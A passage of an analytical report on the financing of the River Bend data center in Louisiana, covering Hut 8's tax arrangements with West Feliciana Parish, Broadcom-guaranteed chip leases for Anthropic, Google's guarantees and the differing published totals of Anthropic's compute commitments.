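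Hut 8 also gets a discount of about 25% on property tax. It leases the land from a local industrial development board and makes payments in lieu of taxes, an arrangement that Amazon and Meta also use in Louisiana. Officials estimated that a $10 billion project would normally owe $125 million a year, so the payments would be about $94 million.

The deal could greatly increase the parish's revenue. West Feliciana collected $41 million a year in tax before the project, according to WJBO's *Parish Officials Say Data Center Will Generate Millions For West Feliciana* (2025). Havard expects a first payment of about $60 million in July 2027 and the full amount from 2028. The parish government, school board and sheriff's office will share the money. WBRZ's *How Hut 8's $10 million pre-payment to West Feliciana Parish was spent* (2026) reported that their three representatives also make up the development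 board that leases Hut 8 the land. St. Francisville, where Hut 8 is building, gets no share, though its police and fire departments serve the area. Havard said the town had made no formal request, according to WBRZ's *Per current $100m Hut 8 agreement with parish, town of St. Francisville*.

These sums depend heavily on the chips, because the payments are based on the assessed value of the building and the equipment inside. If the tenant installed fewer machines, or their value fell quickly, the parish could receive much less. The payments also matter for Google's guarantee, because Fluidstack would normally cover them as the tenant. At $94 million a year, they would be about 70% of Genoot's estimate for all pass-through costs, which already looked too low to include the electricity.

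The project will bring few permanent jobs for its size. Louisiana Economic Development expects at least 75 direct jobs and another 193 indirect ones. Business Report's *Hut 8’s West Feliciana data center to fund its own water* gave 200 permanent positions, but it also put the data center's opening in October 2026, so the state's number is probably safer. The property-tax discount alone is worth about $400,000 a year for each of the 75 jobs. Tax revenue is the stronger argument for the project for the parish.

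In July 2026 Hut 8 advanced the parish $10 million, which the parish will repay without interest out of the first regular payment. The school board received $5.3 million, the parish government $3.9 million and the sheriff's office $800,000, and much of the money went to staff bonuses. Hut 8 is also spending $16 million on water infrastructure, which could benefit more than 4,000 households, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Commits $16 Million to Expand Water Infrastructure*. Havard said the project would never have happened without the closed-loop water system that Hut 8 agreed to build.

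A week after the groundbreaking, *Hut 8 donated to Gov. Landry's PAC* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that a company tied to Hut 8 had given money to a political action committee affiliated with the governor just over three months before the ceremony. WBRZ's *Firm with Hut 8 ties donated $25K to Gov. Landry's PAC* (2026) put the gift at $25,000. The station's tags for the story include US Data Mining Group Inc. and Cajun PAC II, presumably the donor and the committee.

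The state had announced its support for River Bend about six months before the donation, and the sales-tax rebate comes from a law passed in 2024, so the timing gives little reason to think the donation secured those terms. But Hut 8 still hoped to expand the campus, so it had an interest in good relations with the state.

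## How the chips are paid for and what Anthropic owes

Hut 8's bond pays for a building with power and cooling but no computers. The chips will cost far more than the building. Anthropic is getting them through a separate lease, with different lenders and Broadcom instead of Google as guarantor.

### The $35 billion chip lease

In June 2026 Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone launched AI XPV, a platform to finance chips for AI developers. Its first deal, which Apollo (2026) and its partners announced on 9 June, provides $35 billion for more than 1,000 MW of computing capacity that Anthropic will install at Fluidstack sites. A special-purpose vehicle raises the money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. Anthropic therefore leases the chips directly, but uses the River Bend building only through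 Fluidstack.

| Source of the money | Amount | Return to investors | Does Broadcom back it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 senior notes | $6.0 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 senior notes | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B junior notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | What is left after the debt | No |

The vehicle repays the senior notes first, so the junior investors lose money before the senior ones. Atlas SP Partners, Apollo's structured-finance arm, supplied the equity and effectively owns the vehicle, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

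Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Unlike the River Bend bond, this avoids interest on money that is not yet needed. A person familiar with the contracts told The Information that the chip leases start when the data centers are ready, according to 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. If Hut 8 finishes late, Anthropic should not have to pay for chips that cannot yet be installed.

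The companies do not appear to have published River Bend's share of the chips. Epoch AI lists five Fluidstack sites for the chips, with a total IT capacity of 1,428 MW, 17% of it at River Bend. Splitting the financing in proportion to capacity would give River Bend about $6.1 billion. If the money pays for only slightly more than 1,000 MW, as the announcement suggests, the cost is nearer $35 million per megawatt and River Bend's chips would cost about $8.6 billion. Both figures are below the $10 billion the local press reported for the tenants' equipment.

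Repaying $34.5 billion of notes over five years, at a blended rate of about 6%, takes roughly $8.2 billion a year. River Bend's share would be $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion a year, compared with $376 million for the first year's rent on the building.

### What Broadcom guarantees

Broadcom's guarantee covers at most $29 billion, a figure that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* traced to Broadcom's quarterly report. Reuters also took that figure from a filing, in a story KSL carried as *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Other press reports put the guarantee at $30 billion to $31 billion. The notes that Broadcom supports have a face value of $30 billion. Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays. Anthropic will probably have repaid some of the early notes before lenders release the last of the money, which would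 explain why the maximum is slightly below the face value.

Broadcom owes nothing unless Anthropic defaults. If Anthropic does default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers whatever the senior investors are still owed. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying with $20 billion of senior notes outstanding, and the racks sold for $12 billion. Broadcom would pay the other $8 billion, and the junior investors would get nothing. The resale price is the main uncertainty, because no one has sold used TPUs on this scale.

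The junior notes give a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth. Investors wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest on them than on the A2 notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that gap as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the A2 investors also get paid first.

Broadcom is taking a real risk to sell chips. In May 2026 it had $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt, although its operations had brought in $18.8 billion over the previous six months. Campbell and Pau of The Information called Broadcom's guarantee a bigger gamble than similar deals by Nvidia, which has more money. S&P expected a mildly negative effect on Broadcom's credit.

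An Anthropic default could also trigger Google's guarantee at River Bend if Fluidstack then failed to pay its rent. Google could then control the building, and Broadcom could control the chips inside it. The building and the chips wouldn't be worth much without each other, so both companies would have good reason to keep the site running.

Broadcom repeated the arrangement on a larger scale in October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new vehicle that will buy chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom guarantees only the senior part, about $43.5 billion according to Reuters' sources. That leaves investors with no Broadcom guarantee on about 31% of the money, up from 15% in June, which suggests they had become more willing to rely on Anthropic itself. But Broadcom's two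 guarantees together could approach $72.5 billion, more than its total debt in May. Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it did several such deals in quick succession.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under a March 2026 contract, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent on chips. The notes cover fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, which is apparently separate from the Apollo vehicle. Interest is normally 9% a year, added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

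### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic describes these obligations in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The River Bend bond alone is almost seven times that amount. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

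Anthropic's capital spending is low because other companies buy the assets and Anthropic promises to pay for their use. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It usually arranges computing power 12 to 18 months before it needs it. In the newer version of this approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has partners run them in dedicated buildings.

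River Bend fits this description closely. Fluidstack leased the building in December 2025, the chip financing followed in June 2026, and the first hall is due in 2027. Anthropic also names a Fluidstack company as a provider of data-center development and operations. This role is wider than a tenant's and helps explain why Fluidstack appears at so many of Anthropic's sites. The first Anthropic Direct data center opened in 2026, so it can't be River Bend.

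Anthropic acknowledges that some of its cloud providers and chip partners have supported the build-out with capital or credit. Google's rent guarantee and Broadcom's support for the chip notes are examples.

The strategy leaves Anthropic with contracts of different lengths. The chip leases run for five years, the River Bend building lease for 15, and some of Anthropic's power and data-center contracts for 20. When the lease on River Bend's first chips ends, Fluidstack will still owe about $5.0 billion in rent, and someone will have to fill the building with newer chips to earn that money.

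### Why the published totals differ

Reporters and analysts have published very different totals for what Anthropic owes.

| Total | Who gives it | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing purchases |
| $518 billion | Reuters | Planned spending with six partners, from a confidential draft |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for later TPU capacity |
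| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All computing commitments |

The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters report that KSL published in September as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The total consists of $161.2 billion of chip leases connected with Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI spending with 90 days' notice. The first four items add up to 80% of the total, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

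*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses the October filing. The total includes $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, an estimate that Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. Forlini dates the other $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which cannot be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to no more than $105 billion on that day, according to Global Data Center Hub.

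The deals also kept changing, and Anthropic's possible spending with Musk's companies had risen to $120.5 billion by October. Kahn's two figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) are so far apart because he counted cloud purchases separately from chip leases. Mowshowitz gives the highest total in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

According to the filing, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June, and it later signed or amended agreements worth another $245 billion. These figures total $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that they overlap.

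Adding up the figures that different companies report would be worse, because it could count the same dollar more than once. At River Bend, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays Hut 8, and Hut 8's subsidiary pays its bondholders. The same dollar could appear in Anthropic's commitments, Hut 8's $7.0 billion lease and the $3.25 billion bond, while Alphabet reports a guarantee against its nonpayment.

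In the October version, Anthropic left its own total blank, to be filled in by a later amendment. It closed the share sale on 20 November, after investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The totals above predate the final prospectus, which may have updated them.

### Cheap capacity for a fast-growing company

Epoch AI makes the best case for this financing. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion plan with Fluidstack, and investors then lent nearly $50 billion for the chips and buildings. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of financing is unlikely to limit AI computing in the near term.

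The timing makes this a weaker test. Epoch AI says much of the money was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped, but the chip notes, about 69% of the total, closed in June 2026, and annualized revenue had already passed $47 billion by May. Most of the money therefore came from lenders who were judging a much larger company than the one that announced the plan.

The guarantees seem to have lowered interest rates. The junior chip notes and the notes to Broadcom, which rely on Anthropic's credit without a guarantor, carry rates of 8.5% and 9%. The guaranteed A2 notes and River Bend bond carry rates of 5.75% and 6.192%. The comparison is rough because the guaranteed debts also have better collateral or an earlier claim on the money.

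Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply, which makes added capacity valuable. One estimate puts its future revenue from the River Bend site in Louisiana at $1.3 billion a month, but the basis for that figure is unclear. A rough check using Anthropic's accounts gives a much lower figure. Chips, rent and pass-through costs at River Bend should come to between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion a year, before Fluidstack's own charges. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, or about $2.07 of revenue per dollar spent on computing. At that rate, River Bend would bring in $330 million to $430 million a month.

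Kahn puts the direct cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year and revenue at $16.28 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar of cost. At that ratio, River Bend would bring in $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion a month. This estimate is plausible only if every chip serves paying customers, but much of Anthropic's computing goes into research and training new models. The estimate also assumes that prices hold up until the site is full, probably in 2028.

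### Fixed bills and Google's several roles

Kahn is mainly concerned that Anthropic has signed long contracts for computing power while its customers can leave at short notice. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. By the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had committed to buying about 25 times that much. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering them lower prices.

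The mismatch did no harm while revenue was rising faster than costs. Computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and competitors could force it to cut prices while its bills stayed the same. Its cash gives it some time. Mowshowitz put its holdings at $131 billion before the share sale, which would cover River Bend's annual chip and building costs many times over, but only about half of the purchase commitments.

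Google's several roles make this harder to judge. It owns about 14% of Anthropic, sells it cloud services, develops the chips with Broadcom, guarantees rent at Anthropic's data centers and competes with it through the Gemini models. Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less with Google than it promised. According to Rijo, Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

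These roles give Google a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business, but they could also cause several losses at once in a downturn. If Anthropic's sales fell, Google might withhold funding just as Anthropic needed it, while Google's stake in Anthropic lost value and its rent guarantees became more likely to cost it money. Google probably has the right to take over the River Bend lease, which would reduce its loss because, unlike an ordinary guarantor, it could use the data center itself.

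Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it buys. Anthropic Direct reduces its dependence on their clouds, but at River Bend the company still relies on Google's chips and credit, so it is less independent there than leasing its own equipment might suggest.

### The leases after River Bend

In July 2026 Anthropic leased about 401 MW directly from TeraWulf at Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years and about $19 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives delivery dates from late 2027 to early 2028. Fluidstack is not a party to this lease, so TeraWulf has a direct claim on Anthropic. TeraWulf still expected an investment-grade company it did not name to support the payments.

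The rent is not obviously lower without Fluidstack as an intermediary. TeraWulf's lease, which has none, averages $197 per kilowatt per month over 20 years, if its 401 MW is IT capacity. River Bend's would average $172 over the same length of time. The two leases may divide costs differently, and TeraWulf signed when demand for sites was even stronger.

Google may be the unnamed supporter, but that is a guess. *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, a summary of reporting by The Information and Reuters, reports that in June Anthropic had more than a dozen preliminary leases for over 1,000 MW and was discussing a Google guarantee for Anthropic's own leases. Neither company had confirmed the talks, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Preliminary Leases for Over 1GW of U.S. Data Center Capacity*. Anthropic has also started to act as a guarantor, for up to $500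 million of a data-center operator's electricity payments.

Under a reported deal with the cloud company Lambda, Anthropic would use another Hut 8 campus, Beacon Point in Texas. Kahn lists Lambda among Anthropic's suppliers, but Hut 8 has not named the tenant at Beacon Point. If the report is right, the deal would have much the same structure as River Bend, with Hut 8 as landlord, a cloud company in the middle and Anthropic as the user. Hut 8's running totals imply rent of about $19.6 billion over 15 years for 704 MW, or $155 per kilowatt per month, close to River Bend's $159.

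The unnamed AI developer that signed Hut 8's lease of 1 December 2026 may or may not be Anthropic. It is also renting without a cloud company in between. It is paying an average of $167 a month per kilowatt of utility capacity, about 35% more than River Bend's rent would average over the same 18 years. The higher price makes sense if the power is already connected, because the tenant would not have to wait for a new grid connection.
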